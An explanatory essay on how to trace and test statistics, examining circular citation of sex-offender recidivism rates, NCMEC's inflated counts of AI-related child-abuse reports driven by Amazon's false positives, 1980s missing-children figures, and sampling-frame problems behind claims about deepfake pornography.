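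That article is the first source of the figure. It states that most untreated sex offenders released from prison commit more offenses, "indeed, as many as 80% do", and gives no reference. The lead author, Robert Freeman-Longo, was a counselor who ran a treatment program in an Oregon prison, and the article was about that program. He contrasted the 80 percent with a lower rate he claimed for men who completed the program, also without support. Like DeepMedia and DeepStrike, he had a service to promote, which is a reason to want evidence from somebody else, though it doesn't make the figure false.

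A year after *McKune*, the Court upheld Alaska's public register of sex offenders in *Smith v. Doe* (2003), even for people convicted before the register existed. Kennedy, now writing for a majority, quoted his own phrase "frightening and high" but applied it to the risk posed by "sex offenders". He dropped "untreated", "estimated" and "as high as", so a guess at the upper limit for untreated offenders became a description of everyone on the register.

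Lower courts then cited the Supreme Court. Ellman and Ellman found the phrase in 91 judicial opinions and in briefs from 101 cases. Iowa's Supreme Court used it to uphold limits on where offenders could live. It claimed that "numerous authorities" had acknowledged the risk but cited only *Smith*. In 2017, a lawyer for North Carolina repeated the claim to the Supreme Court while defending a law that barred registered offenders from social media. He cited the Court as the source of the high rate, according to a column by Adam Liptak of the *New York Times*, reprinted by FJI as *Dubious Data Belies Supreme Court's Stance on Repeat Sex Offenders*.

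Researchers have measured much lower rates. Ellman and Ellman rely mainly on a 2014 analysis in which Karl Hanson and colleagues combined 21 studies of 7,740 released sex offenders, followed for an average of 8.2 years. They grouped the offenders by a standard risk score. In the high-risk group, about a quarter of the total, nearly 20 percent committed a new sex offense within five years and 32 percent within 15. The low-risk group's rates were about 2.5 percent and 5 percent, and the moderate-risk group's five-year rate was 6.7 percent. Weighting the three groups by size gives a five-year rate of roughly 10 percent.

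Sex offenders may not be much more likely than other released prisoners to commit a sex offense after release. In a study of people released in Ontario in 2004, 3.7 percent of the sex offenders and 3.2 percent of the offenders with no known history of sex crimes committed a sex offense within about four and a half years. The difference was not statistically significant.

The studies in Hanson's analysis counted only offenses that led to a charge or a conviction. Many victims never go to the police, so the true rates must be higher. But the high-risk group would reach 80 percent within 15 years only if about 70 percent of its men with no recorded new offense had committed one undetected. The studies can't strictly rule that out, but nothing in the *Psychology Today* article supports it, and Kennedy was not writing only about the quarter of offenders at highest risk.

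Ellman and Ellman traced a second claim to an even weaker source. In his brief in *Smith*, the Solicitor General described sex offenders as "the least likely to be cured" and "the most likely to reoffend", citing the Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Statistics. The cited document is a collection of speeches from a 1998 conference, and its cover sheet disclaims the department's endorsement. The words came from a speech by Florence Shapiro, a Texas state senator, who introduced them with "I like to say". Supporters of a 2006 California ballot measure then quoted her words as coming from a Justice Department report, and the California Supreme Court repeated that attribution in 2015. A researcher who asked Shapiro's office in 2007 for the basis of the statement was promised an answer but never received one.

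### Signs of a circular citation

Citations are circular when writers support a figure by citing each other and none has evidence for it. A reader who finds the figure in five places may think five people have checked it.

The 80 percent figure passed in a line from a magazine to the Supreme Court, although by 2017 the Court's own words were being cited back to it as evidence. The deepfake figure hasn't been shown to form a circle either, because we don't know where the British officials got it. But if a minister now cited Lyu, a professor of computer science, the trail would run from the government to Lyu, then to DeepStrike and back to the government, and three independent experts would appear to agree.

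The clearest warning is when the exact same figure is credited to different sources. Writers have credited the eight million figure to DeepMedia, DeepStrike and the British government, always with the same 500,000 for 2023. Separate counts of something this hard to define would almost certainly differ. Dates can also rule out a supposed source. DeepStrike's page appeared in September 2025, about seven months after the first British case study, so the British officials cannot have got the number from DeepStrike.

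Another warning sign is a forecast that is later reported, unchanged, as the actual figure. Early in 2025 the British government projected eight million for that year, and in 2026 it reported eight million. Real counts also tend to come with breakdowns, such as totals by month, country or type of file, and nobody has published any for this figure.

Shared mistakes can show who copied from whom. Anyone who says deepfakes grow 900 percent a year probably took the figure from Lyu's article or from a common source, because the underlying numbers don't produce it. Corrections can contain mistakes too. Pacific Standard's *What’s the Real Rate of Sex-Crime Recidivism?* retells the Ellmans' work but dates the 1988 manual to 1998. A writer who repeats the 1998 date has probably read the magazine and not the original article.

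### What to write when there is no method

The first step is to ask whoever published the figure where it came from, what it counts, and which place and period it covers. A press office may answer the same day. In Britain, anyone can also send a government department a freedom of information request, which it normally has to answer within 20 working days.

If no method turns up, it is often simplest to leave the number out. The British press release announced a plan to test deepfake detection tools, and the case for testing them would be just as strong without the figure of eight million. A writer who needs to mention the figure, perhaps because a minister has used it, can describe its history: "The UK government has said that about eight million deepfakes were shared in 2025. It has not published a method, and it gave the same number as a projection early that year." Adding "reportedly"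 or "an estimated" is not enough, because most readers assume that an estimate is based on data.

A writer should claim no more about a figure than the trace shows. It is accurate to call the eight million "unsupported", but calling it "false" or "inflated" would require evidence of the true number, which nobody has. A writer should also avoid calculating anything from the figure, such as a growth rate or a cost per deepfake, because the result would look more precise than its source. If the argument needs a number, a narrower one with a published method is safer, as long as the writer states its limits. For example, Resemble AI's figure of 1,567 verified incidents in 2025 covers only cases that one company could document.

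It helps to keep the copied sentences and the search date with the finished work, because the available evidence can change. DeepStrike corrected its page 14 months after publishing it, and the Home Office could still release a method for the eight million figure.

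## Checking what was counted

A figure can come from a real count by a known organization and still mislead people who misunderstand what the organization counted. Readers can check this by finding the form, checkbox or rule that determines whether an event is counted, and then asking what else would qualify. For example, a mere mention of AI is enough for the FBI's "AI Related" label.

A total of reports or images is also not a count of children or offenders. One report to the CyberTipline can contain several files, and the same file can appear in thousands of reports. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, companies submitted 29.4 million images that year, and fewer than half were unique.

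DeLaune told the Senate that NCMEC's total for reports connected with generative AI had risen from 4,700 to 67,000. The total then reached 485,000 in the first half of 2025 and 1.5 million for the full year. These are real counts, unlike the figure of eight million deepfakes, because somebody filed each report. But journalists and lawmakers mistook them for counts of AI-generated abuse images, which account for only a small part of the 2025 total.

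### The "Generative AI" checkbox

Companies report to the CyberTipline on a standard form, and NCMEC added a "Generative AI" checkbox to it in October 2023. Boostport's *cybertipline* (2026), a software package generated from the form's technical specification, includes the question behind the checkbox, "Does the file contain content that is believed to be Generative Artificial Intelligence?" A company should therefore check the box only if it believes that AI made that particular file. The specification has no AI tag for a report as a whole. The form also has no separate checkbox for when a company catches a user typing requests for abuse images, or finds a photograph of real abuse in data it collected to train a model. The company can only explain these events in a text field.

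Companies used the box more loosely than its wording suggests. Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that a check mark could mean new AI-generated material, a text prompt asking for it, an attempt to upload a known abuse image as part of a prompt, or real abuse images in training data. Pfefferkorn learned this from interviews with companies and NCMEC in early 2025.

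The checkbox can't be the whole explanation, though. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* states that companies marked just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated from 2023 to 2025. That is hard to reconcile with Pfefferkorn's statement that Amazon alone checked the box 380,000 times in six months. Amazon's reports may not have included the files, so there was nothing to mark, and NCMEC may have classified the reports by some other sign, such as the sending account's name, "Amazon AI Services". NCMEC describes the total as reports with a "nexus" to generative AI but does not spell out what establishes one.

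The same page contains evidence that companies undercount AI-generated files. Over those three years, NCMEC's own staff labeled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, about 14 times as many as the companies did. The STOP CSAM Act, a bill in Congress, would let the government fine a platform $50,000 to $250,000 for knowingly leaving out that a file is AI-generated when that information is reasonably available, according to Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act*. If it passed, companies would probably label more files, and the count would rise even if offenders made no more images.

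### Amazon's 380,000 reports

The *New York Times* published the half-year total of 485,000 in July 2025. Its article, which The Star reprinted as *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025), opened with a "new flood" of abuse material "created by artificial intelligence". Engadget's *Reports indicate a massive uptick in AI-generated CSAM throughout the internet* said Amazon had reported 380,000 "instances of AI-generated CSAM". A day after its article, the *Times* added a correction, quoted in Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, which said the 485,000 included attempts to create material as well as AI-generated material. Amazon's reports, which made up 78 percent of the total, involved neither AI-generated material nor attempts to create it.

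In September, NCMEC published its own half-year figures in *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025). It put the number of AI-related reports at 440,419, about 45,000 fewer than the *Times* had, and did not explain the difference. The release attributed a jump in trafficking reports to a new reporting law, but it gave no such explanation for the AI reports and did not mention Amazon. John Shehan, an NCMEC vice president, said that the statistics "represent children experiencing unthinkable harm".

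Bloomberg reporters found the explanation in January 2026, in an investigation that The Star reprinted as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data*. An Amazon spokesperson told them that none of the company's reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had been scanning data it gathered to train AI models and reporting apparent matches with known abuse images of real victims. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) notes that US law requires companies to report what they find but does not require them to scan for it.

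Amazon's tool computed a code, called a hash, from each image and compared it with the hashes of known abuse images. If such a tool accepts near matches, it can find cropped or resized copies, but it also flags innocent images with similar hashes. Amazon told Bloomberg that it had deliberately set a loose threshold and that this produced "a high percentage of false positives".

Amazon later had people review all 1,098,047 reports it had made from training data in 2025. They confirmed 4,376 as abuse material and judged 99.6 percent to be false positives, which Amazon then retracted. The company had scanned billions of items, so the tool had wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000. But real abuse images were so rare in the data that false alarms outnumbered them 250 to one. If the same rate held in the first half of the year, about 1,500 of the 380,000 reports concerned abuse material of any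 kind.

So a reader who followed the story would have thought the same figure, 380,000, referred first to new AI-generated images, then to photographs of real victims, and finally to innocent images that a scanner had matched by mistake.

In the letter, Pfefferkorn blamed both organizations. She criticized NCMEC for relying on one ambiguous checkbox and for publishing a total without a breakdown, which left the public misinformed for six months. She added that Amazon could have explained its reports in a few sentences from the start. NCMEC replied that it was already modernizing the form, but that any form's usefulness depends on the information companies choose to enter. It said that Amazon had sent neither the files nor their hash values, and that NCMEC had learned of the false positives only the previous week.

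In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon responded that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would lack the details investigators need, because the data came from third parties. It also said it had set up a channel to keep them separate from its other reports. Both accounts can be true, since Amazon could have warned that the reports would be hard to act on without warning that nearly all of them would be wrong. NCMEC has since noted significant improvements in Amazon's reports in early 2026.

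### From 7,000 to 1.5 million

NCMEC published the missing breakdown on March 31, 2026, in *The Work Never Stops* (2026). The last column of this table shows whether a report in each category must involve an abuse image that AI made or altered.

| What the reports concerned | Reports in 2025 | AI-made or AI-altered image? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, with no actionable information | 1.1 million | No, according to Amazon |
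| Users altering or manipulating abuse files with AI tools, without prompts | More than 145,000 | Probably, if the tool produced anything |
| A connection with AI, but too little information to tell what it was | More than 133,000 | Unknown |
| Users trying to generate abuse material with uploaded images and text prompts | More than 30,000 | Only if the attempt succeeded |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | More than 12,000 | Not necessarily |
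| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | Over 7,000 | Yes |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 | Not necessarily |
| **Sum of the categories** | **About 1.43 million** | |
| **NCMEC's total** | **More than 1.5 million** | |

The categories add up to about 70,000 less than the total. Rounding may explain some of the gap, because NCMEC gives most of the figures as minimums. It probably doesn't explain any of the gap in Amazon's figure, because the company's own count is slightly under 1.1 million. The gap is about ten times the size of the category that best fits the headlines, which covers users generating or possessing AI-made material.

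Someone who asks how many AI-related reports NCMEC received in 2025 could defend several answers:

- **7,000** counts reports of users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material.
- **37,000** adds attempts to generate it with prompts.
- **182,000** also adds the use of AI tools on existing abuse files. NCMEC uses this figure in its annual report, for offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such material.
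- **330,000** covers every category except Amazon's reports. Subtracting those reports from the published total gives 400,000 instead.
- **1.5 million** includes everything.

The most suitable figure depends on the law in question. For a bill about possessing AI-generated images, 7,000 is closest. For a duty on AI companies to block abusive requests, attempts matter as much as successes, so 182,000 may be better. The weakness of that figure is that four-fifths of it comes from the 145,000 reports about existing files, which NCMEC has described in two ways. The March release describes users who "alter or manipulate" the files, while NCMEC's page about generative AI uses the phrase "engage or alter", which might include uploading an abuse image to a chatbot that refused to process it.

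None of the five answers measures how much AI-generated material exists. The count from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that assesses images individually, is closer to what most people picture, but it covers only the material IWF finds. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports 449,298 abuse images for 2025, of which 4,586, or 1 percent, were AI-generated. Each unit in the count is one image that fits a stated description, so readers can tell what an increase of one means.

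The total of 1.5 million is also out of date because it includes 1,093,671 reports that Amazon retracted. If NCMEC removed them, about 406,000 would remain. The annual report still gives the larger figure, although it includes an explanation of Amazon's share.

### How much of the 2024 total was Amazon's?

The 67,000 reports for 2024 may have the same problem on a smaller scale. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports that year. If NCMEC counted all of them as AI-related, which it has not confirmed, they made up 46 percent of the total. Amazon says it detected 30,744 pieces of content in 2024 while checking training data and hosting models, so some of its reports may have come from customers' use of AI rather than from training data.

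NCMEC's *2023 CyberTipline Reports by Electronic Service Providers (ESP)* (2024) lists Amazon and Amazon Photos but not Amazon AI Services, so that account either did not exist in 2023 or filed nothing. Much of the rise in AI-related reports from 2023 to 2024 may therefore reflect one company's decision to start scanning. The timing is consistent with that, because NCMEC counted only 6,835 of 2024's 67,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year.

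Taking Amazon AI Services out of every year gives a rough series for everybody else:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI-related reports | 4,700 | 67,000 | 1.5 million |
| Without Amazon AI Services | 4,700 | About 36,000 | 330,000 to 400,000 |

Without Amazon's reports, the 2024 rise falls from about fourteenfold to eightfold, and the 2025 rise from about 22-fold to between nine- and elevenfold. Amazon's reports therefore inflated the increase but don't account for all of it. Pfefferkorn overcorrected in January by concluding that reports of AI-generated abuse material were "very low-volume" and that there had never been a massive increase. That conclusion relied partly on an NCMEC official's remark to Bloomberg that, apart from Amazon's, AI-related reports had come in "really, really small volumes". But OpenAI alone had filed 75,000 in the first half of 2025, and two months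 after the letter, NCMEC published a breakdown with at least 330,000 reports from sources other than Amazon's AI account. Pfefferkorn's description fits the 7,000 but is harder to apply to the 182,000.

### The totals in legislation

Senator John Cornyn used the half-year figure less than two weeks after it appeared. *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), his office's announcement of the PROACTIV AI Data Act, stated that "AI-generated material has proliferated at an alarming rate" and cited "nearly half a million incidents of AI-related CSAM" in six months as evidence. The announcement calls the reports incidents and treats AI-related reports as a measure of AI-generated material. Cornyn's staff could hardly have known better in July, because neither Amazon nor NCMEC had yet explained the reports publicly.

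The bill would encourage AI developers to screen their training data for abuse images, as Amazon was doing when it produced most of the half million. If the bill succeeded, more companies would screen their data and the figure would probably go up. The press release also contained better evidence for the bill, a Stanford study that found more than 3,000 likely abuse images in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train many image generators. Amazon's 4,376 confirmed items are now further evidence that training data can contain abuse images. Its million false positives are relevant to another part of the bill, which would have a federal standards agency write guidance on how to screen.

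One case gave the Maine legislature a stronger reason to act than any of the totals. *How Maine is wading into the regulation of explicit AI-generated images* (Davis, 2026) describes a man who used AI to turn photographs of children at a soccer game into sexual images. Police knew who he was but could not charge him under state law. The case was enough to show a gap in the law, which the bill LD 524 would close. Davis also reported that NCMEC had received 67,000 reports "of AI-generated" material in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's investigation showed that this description was wrong, but the argument for the bill does not depend on either figure.

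In California, the staff analysis of *AB 1946* (2026), a bill on how social media users report abuse material, cites the 1,325 percent rise between 2023 and 2024. The analysis dates from May 2026, after NCMEC's breakdown, but does not use the 2025 totals. The staff accurately described the reports as "involving Generative AI" but did not mention how many of the 2024 reports might be Amazon's. The omission matters little here because the bill covers all kinds of abuse material and the AI figure is background. Without Amazon AI Services, the rise would be about 670 percent, and nothing in the bill would need to change.

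In August 2026, North Dakota's legislative staff wrote a memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Impacts on Children*, for a committee on AI and data centers. It states that the misuse of AI to create abuse material "has dramatically increased", and cites as evidence 1.5 million tips "related to GAI CSAM" in 2025, up from 67,000. The staff give two examples of what the tips include: users generating or possessing AI-made material, and users attempting to generate it. Those examples describe about 37,000 reports, or 2.5 percent of the total. The memorandum does not mention Amazon, although NCMEC had published the breakdown more than four months earlier. A legislator who read only this document would reasonably conclude that offenders had used AI to make abuse images in most of the 1.5 million cases.

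In the same month, an article published by the National Association of Attorneys General used 400,000 for 2025, which leaves out Amazon's reports, instead of 1.5 million. It also cited the 182,000 correctly but wrongly called them "actionable". NCMEC had used that word to describe what Amazon's reports lacked, and did not say that all of the 182,000 contained enough information for police to act.

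### Missing children in the 1980s

NCMEC grew out of a campaign whose best-known statistics had a similar flaw. In July 1981, six-year-old Adam Walsh was abducted from a Florida shopping mall and murdered. Over the next few years, campaigners and members of Congress repeatedly said that 1.5 million American children went missing each year and that strangers abducted 50,000 of them. Dairies printed missing children's photographs on milk cartons, and schools and police departments fingerprinted pupils in case they disappeared.

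In *Threatened Children* (1990), the sociologist Joel Best examined how campaigners built these claims. They typically illustrated the problem with a murder such as Adam's. But their definition of a missing child also covered teenagers who ran away, often for only a night or two, and children whom one divorced parent had kept from the other. This broad definition made the total large, but the public came to think of the murders as typical cases. Best calls it "domain expansion" when advocates stretch an accepted problem to include further cases, which are then treated as being as urgent as the original one.

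The campaigners had reasons for using a broad definition. A 13-year-old runaway can be in serious danger, and parents often cannot know at first whether a child has run away or been kidnapped. Police had sometimes refused to search because they assumed the child had left voluntarily. These are good reasons to record every disappearance, but not to describe the total as kidnappings.

The first national study, the National Incidence Studies of Missing, Abducted, Runaway, and Thrownaway Children (NISMART), appeared in 1990. David Finkelhor, Gerald Hotaling and Andrea Sedlak led the research for the Justice Department. They used police records, a large telephone survey of households and other sources to estimate the number of each kind of case separately for 1988.

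| Category, broadest definition | What qualified | Estimated children |
|---|---|---|
| Runaways | Leaving home without permission and staying away overnight | 450,700 |
| Lost, injured or otherwise missing | Missing for anything from a few minutes to a night, depending on age | 438,200 |
| Family abductions | A relative taking or keeping a child in breach of a custody arrangement | 354,100 |
| Thrownaways | A parent telling a child to leave, refusing to let them return or abandoning them | 127,100 |
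| Abductions by people outside the family | Meeting the legal definition of abduction | 3,200 to 4,600 |

The legal definition was wide. It could cover forcing a child more than 20 feet, or into a car or building, or detaining one for more than an hour. Within this group, the researchers used "stereotypical kidnapping" for the kind most people imagine, in which a stranger took a child and kept them overnight, carried them at least 50 miles, demanded a ransom, killed them or intended to keep them permanently. They estimated that 200 to 300 children a year were kidnapped in this way.

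The five categories add up to about 1.37 million, close to the campaign's 1.5 million. The researchers advised against adding them because the categories described separate problems and many of the children were not literally missing, as their parents knew where they were. The campaign's larger figure was therefore roughly right, but only under a definition of "missing" that few listeners had in mind.

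The figure of 50,000 is harder to defend. It was at least ten times the study's estimate under the legal definition and about 170 to 250 times its estimate of stereotypical kidnappings, and nobody had published a method for it. Still, a broad enough definition could produce a number that large. When Finkelhor and colleagues repeated the study for 1999, they used different criteria for abductions by people outside the family, including acquaintances, and estimated 58,200, of which only about 115 were stereotypical kidnappings.

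Critics of the 50,000 figure relied on a count that was too low. In the mid-1980s, they pointed out that the FBI had investigated only 67 abductions by strangers in 1984, but local police handled many cases without the FBI. The later estimate of 200 to 300 was three to four times as high.

Congress passed two laws before any national study was available. The Missing Children Act of 1982 let parents find out whether the FBI's national crime computer listed their child. The Missing Children's Assistance Act of 1984 provided for a national clearinghouse, which NCMEC became when it opened that year. A national computer record helps find runaways as well as kidnapped children, so the 1982 law did not depend on the 50,000 figure. The breakdown mattered more for deciding where to spend money. Runaways may need shelters, and custody disputes may need courts that enforce one another's orders, while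 fingerprinting pupils does little for either group. Lawmakers had acted on the total, and they received the breakdown six years later from NISMART, the research that the 1984 law ordered.

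## Checking where the counters looked

A count can have a clear source and a sensible definition and still mislead because of where the counters searched. Statisticians use the term "sampling frame" for the set of places or people they draw cases from. The frame matters most when someone turns a count into a percentage of the whole, as in "96 percent of deepfakes are pornographic", because the places left out may contain a very different mix.

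Suppose the internet holds 100,000 deepfake videos, of which 10,000 are sexual. Of the sexual videos, 9,500 are on websites that host little else. The other 90,000 videos are jokes, scams and political clips, 500 of which are on channels that advertise themselves as sources of deepfakes. All the remaining videos, sexual or not, are scattered across ordinary social media accounts.

| Where a researcher looks | Sexual videos found | Other videos found | Sexual share |
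|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 10,000 | 90,000 | 10% |
| Deepfake pornography sites and deepfake channels | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |
| Ordinary social media accounts | 500 | 89,500 | 0.6% |

All three results could occur even if every item was counted correctly. A larger sample would not help the researcher who got 95 percent, because searching twice as many pornography sites and deepfake channels would give the same share.

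Totals from a partial search are safer to report than shares. That same researcher can truthfully report at least 9,500 sexual deepfakes, because any the search missed would only raise the number. The share could be too high or too low, depending on which kind of video the search missed more often.

### How Deeptrace arrived at 96 percent

The 96 percent figure comes from *The State of Deepfakes* by Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019), a report from Deeptrace (later Sensity). They found 14,678 deepfake videos in June and July 2019 and explain in an appendix how they searched.

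| Where they looked | How they searched | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Nine sites devoted to deepfake pornography | Google searches for "deepfake porn portal" and "deepfake porn website", plus links from deepfake forums | 13,254 |
| The ten most popular general pornography sites | Mostly each site's own search box, with the word "deepfake" | 802 |
| YouTube, Vimeo, LiveLeak and Dailymotion | On YouTube, only channels that mainly publish deepfakes; on the others, a search for "deepfake" | 622 (the remainder) |

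The pornography sites held 14,056 of Deeptrace's videos, or 95.8 percent. The famous figure is therefore the share of the videos found on those sites, and it depends on how thoroughly the company searched them compared with everywhere else.

Deeptrace reasonably restricted its YouTube search, because searching for "deepfake" brought up videos that only discussed deepfakes. But the restriction excluded any face swap on an ordinary comedy channel, and the list of sources did not include Facebook, Twitter or Instagram. The search terms also favored pornography, because people who publish sexual deepfakes often label them so that viewers can find them, while a scammer with a fake celebrity endorsement has a strong incentive not to label it.

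If Deeptrace missed about 13,400 non-sexual videos across the rest of the internet, the true share of sexual videos was 50 percent. Nobody knows whether there were that many in 2019. The company also missed sexual material. Henry Ajder, the lead author, told IEEE Spectrum, in *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*, that the team had largely skipped the dark web and had not searched far beyond English-language sites. The count of 14,678 also excluded still images, such as those made with DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes and had about 95,000 active users in June 2019, according to its sellers. The total was therefore almost certainly too low, but the share could have been too high or too low.

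Two academics, Siwei Lyu and Siddharth Garg, told IEEE Spectrum that they welcomed the report but wanted a university to lead the next count, with peer review, though the next widely quoted count came from another company.

### The 98 percent and the 550 percent rise

Home Security Heroes (later Security Hero), the website whose infographic Price cited to the Senate, published its own *State of Deepfakes* report in 2023. Its analysts studied 95,820 videos, 85 dedicated channels and more than 100 websites linked to deepfakes, Euronews (2023) reported. They found that 98 percent of the videos were pornographic and 99 percent of the people targeted in the pornography were women. The fact-checking organization FactCheckNI says the analysts used a method similar to Deeptrace's, searching for deepfake sites and forums and checking the most popular pornography sites.

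Security Hero could have found nearly the same share of pornography by searching only one pornography site. For *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) collected data in late 2023 on every public video they could find on MrDeepFakes, then the most prominent site of its kind. They found 42,986 videos, equal to 45 percent of Security Hero's total. The non-pornographic 2 percent of that total is only about 1,900 videos, so if Security Hero had searched no pornography site except MrDeepFakes, the pornographic share would still have been about 96 percent.

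The report's other well-known number, a 550 percent rise since 2019, comes from comparing Deeptrace's count of 14,678 videos with Security Hero's 95,820. Security Hero may have searched more places. Sensity had already counted 85,047 videos in December 2020, and Security Hero's total more than two years later was only 13 percent higher. It is more likely that Sensity's and Security Hero's searches differed too much for comparison than that growth had almost stopped, because Han and colleagues found that requests for videos on MrDeepFakes had more than tripled since 2021. The real rise may well have been larger than 550 percent.

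Other figures for the same period differ even more. DeepMedia's forecast of 500,000 for 2023 was more than five times Security Hero's count, although the forecast used a broader measure. In *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes*, the NPCC (2025), which represents British police chiefs, put the rise in sexual deepfakes at 1,780 percent between 2019 and 2024. If both this figure and the 550 percent figure were right, the total would have nearly tripled in a single year.

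### A fact-check in Northern Ireland

On January 26, 2026, the Northern Ireland Assembly debated AI and online violence against women and girls, and three members cited these reports. Connie Egan and Diane Forsythe both gave the 98, 99 and 550 percent figures, and Forsythe said that Security Hero had "assessed all deepfake videos online". Gerry Carroll said that 96 percent of deepfakes were non-consensual pornography and that 99 percent of that material featured women.

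FactCheckNI examined the claims the following week and concluded that each was "supported by evidence". It asked the members for their sources. Egan pointed to the 2023 report, and Carroll's office had used a campaign group's press release that cited Sensity. Forsythe had not replied by publication. FactCheckNI then confirmed that the reports contained the numbers and explained that Carroll's 96 percent came from the older one.

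This checked whether the figures were quoted accurately, which is worth doing and would have caught the radio station's $8 billion figure. It did not test whether either company had searched widely enough to describe all deepfakes. FactCheckNI outlined the search methods but drew no conclusion from them about Forsythe's use of "all", and its main caveat was that the technology is changing quickly. It treated the two totals as a sign of rapid growth without checking whether the searches were comparable. It also cited the International AI Safety Report, a review by academics from many countries, but acknowledged that the first edition had taken its figures from the same 2019 study, so that edition repeated Deeptrace's finding without adding new data.

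The Assembly's decision did not depend on any of this. Members passed a motion calling on the justice minister to have criminal offenses in place no later than England and Wales. The motion, printed in the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2026), contained no statistics. The minister, Naomi Long, promised legislation by March, according to Ní Aodha's *Sexualised deepfakes created ‘every day’ in Northern Ireland, Assembly told*. The share would matter much more to a police force dividing its budget between sexual deepfakes and deepfake fraud.

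An accurate version of the claim would say how the videos were found: "Of 95,820 deepfake videos that a security company found in 2023, mainly by searching deepfake and pornography sites, 98 percent were pornographic."

### Are the targets mostly women?

The claim about women has better support, partly because estimating their share of the targets of sexual deepfakes requires a good sample of only sexual deepfakes. Pornography sites are a reasonable place to start collecting one.

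Han and colleagues checked the gender imbalance without relying on either company's data. They used news stories, celebrity websites and social media profiles to look up the 1,942 people who appeared most often on MrDeepFakes, and identified 95.3 percent as women. Ajder and colleagues had found only women on the five largest deepfake pornography sites they analyzed, but in non-pornographic deepfakes on YouTube they found that 61 percent of the people shown were men. The imbalance is therefore specific to sexual deepfakes. Han and colleagues also repeat the 98 percent figure in their introduction, but they cite it from another source, so their paper adds no evidence for it.

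These findings mostly concern famous people. Deeptrace identified its subjects' gender and profession by matching names against Wikidata, a public database that rarely has entries for private citizens. MrDeepFakes officially allowed only celebrities, but Han and colleagues found that 14 percent of the people they investigated fell far short of the site's threshold for fame. That group included 38 Guatemalan newscasters with little or no following, who appeared in more than 300 videos.

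A fake nude of a classmate may never reach a public website. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) argues that voice-clone scams and intimate images made by victims' peers dominate real incidents, while researchers have concentrated on videos of public figures. These searches offer less direct evidence about private victims. One example is that DeepNude worked only on pictures of women because its developers had trained it on nothing else. It is safe to write that sexual deepfakes overwhelmingly target women, but "99 percent" is too exact a figure for victims neither company could see.

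### What people have seen and suffered

Surveys sample people rather than websites. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute asked people about their exposure to deepfakes for *Behind the Deepfake* (2024). Ofcom, the British communications regulator, ran a poll in June 2024 for *Deepfake Defences*. The consultancy Crest Advisory surveyed 1,700 people in England and Wales for the police in April 2025, and Desroches, Hull and colleagues reported the results in *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* (2025).

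| Survey | Respondents | What they said they had seen |
|---|---|---|
| *Behind the Deepfake* | 1,403 UK adults | Deepfakes of celebrities, 50.2%; of politicians, 34.1%; harmful types, including pornography and scams, 15% on average |
| Ofcom | People aged 16 and over | Any deepfake in the past six months, 43%; of those, a sexual one, 14% |
| Desroches and colleagues | 1,700 people aged 16 and over | Humorous, 43%; scam, 43%; political, 42%; sexual, of a stranger, 21%; sexual, of someone they knew, 14% |

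Desroches and colleagues noticed that their results fit poorly with the claim that the vast majority of deepfake videos are sexual. They suggest that a small proportion of people may make and watch a large proportion of the sexual ones. The MrDeepFakes data are consistent with this, since 1,880 users had posted all of the site's nearly 43,000 videos.

Both kinds of figure could be right, because they measure different things. A fake political speech that ten million people watch adds one to a count of files but could add many respondents to a survey's total. Respondents may also be reluctant to admit watching pornography, and they cannot report a deepfake that fooled them. None of the survey percentages is a share of all deepfakes, so they cannot replace the 96 or 98 percent figures.

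The police survey does show how much the companies' frame left out. Among people who had seen a sexual deepfake of a stranger, 41 percent of men and 17 percent of women had seen one on a pornography site, according to the NPCC, so most had seen such material only elsewhere. A legislator deciding which platforms should have to remove it would learn more from that finding than from the 98 percent figure.

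The survey also asked people whether they had ever created a deepfake, and only 5 percent, or about 85 respondents, said they had. Of those, 34 percent had made a sexual deepfake of someone they knew, and 14 percent had made one of someone they did not know. These groups may overlap, so between 34 and 48 percent of creators had made a sexual deepfake, though 85 people are too few for a precise estimate.

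Jacob Paul reported for the radio station LBC that 7 percent of survey respondents said someone had used their identity in a sexual or intimate deepfake, and that 51 percent of them had told the police. The NPCC's press release on the same survey gives a much lower reporting rate for a different group, people who reported intimate image abuse to the Revenge Porn Helpline. Only 4 percent of them had also reported it to the police. The helpline handles real images as well as fakes, and some people may call it because they do not want to involve the police. An analyst estimating total victims from police records would get a number about 13 times as large with the 4 percent rate as with the 51 percent rate.

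### Marty Rimm's 83.5 percent

In the summer of 1995, while Congress was considering the Communications Decency Act, a bill to restrict indecent material online, a study appeared to show that pornography dominated the internet. Marty Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University, published it in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, and *Time* magazine got exclusive access for a cover story. The best-known finding was that 83.5 percent of images on Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups, were pornographic.

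Rimm drew on separate samples. The larger one consisted of 917,410 explicit pictures, descriptions, stories and film clips. *Talking Back to Time* (Rosenberg, 1995) explained that these came from adult bulletin boards, private computer systems that customers dialed into and that were not part of the internet. The 83.5 percent figure came from Usenet, but only from the groups where people stored images. Other denominators used in the dispute gave very different shares.

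| Share of what? | Pornographic |
|---|---|
| Pictures in Usenet's image groups | 83.5% |
| All Usenet messages | About 3% |
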